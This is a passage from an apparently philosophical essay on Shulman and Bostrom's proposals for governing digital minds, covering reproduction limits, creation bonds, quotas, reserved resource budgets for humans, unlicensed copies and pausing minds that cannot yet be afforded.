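Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a basic income would require limits on reproduction even in the short run. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that digital minds are easy to copy but may be hard to protect, so a state that gives them legal rights can protect only a limited number. It adds that creators owe digital minds support, as parents owe their children, but can't be relied on to provide it without legal pressure.

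A bond protects everyone else if it covers whatever the new mind will receive, which depends on the rule for dividing the budget. In the first row of the table, a new digital mind would receive as much each month as a human needs to subsist under equal stipends, but only about a sixtieth of that under equal welfare. So creating a mind without making others poorer would cost about 60 times as much under equal stipends as under equal welfare.

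Shulman and Bostrom also mention quotas. A limit of 120 million digital minds would keep everyone in the example alive, but it could encourage makers to delete old minds to make room for new ones. To prevent this, each permit would have to stay in use for a full normal lifespan, even if the mind died early.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging whether such limits are fair by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same powers. If humans could turn garden waste into babies, they would probably accept some limits, because unrestricted births would soon bankrupt the welfare system. Humans who could copy themselves might likewise accept a limit that applied to everyone, but they would hardly accept a ban on their having children while other people could have as many as they liked.

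A rule that required every parent or maker to pay for a new mind's energy would treat humans and digital minds alike, but it would cost humans much more. Keeping one human alive for 80 years takes as much energy as keeping 120 digital minds running for that long. Humans could reply that they reproduce too slowly to cause an immediate shortage. This is a good reason to regulate digital minds first, but not to exempt humans permanently.

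Reserving half the budget for humans would protect them without limiting anyone's reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom's plan to set aside 0.01 per cent of a much richer world's resources for humans would work similarly. But any shortage would then fall entirely on digital minds, most of which had no part in causing it.

Some makers would still create minds illegally. Shulman and Bostrom hold that how a mind came into existence makes no difference to its moral status, so an unlicensed copy matters as much as a licensed one. Their later list accepts that a state might restrict the political power of illegal copies to discourage people from making them. Refusing the copies energy is much harder to defend, since they are no more to blame for existing than T was.

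Officials might be able to pause the copies instead. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of some early AIs so that they can receive benefits later, and a government could do the same for minds it can't yet afford to run. A human can't wait for food this way. But the government would have to restart the copies eventually, because a mind that stays paused forever is no better off than a deleted one.
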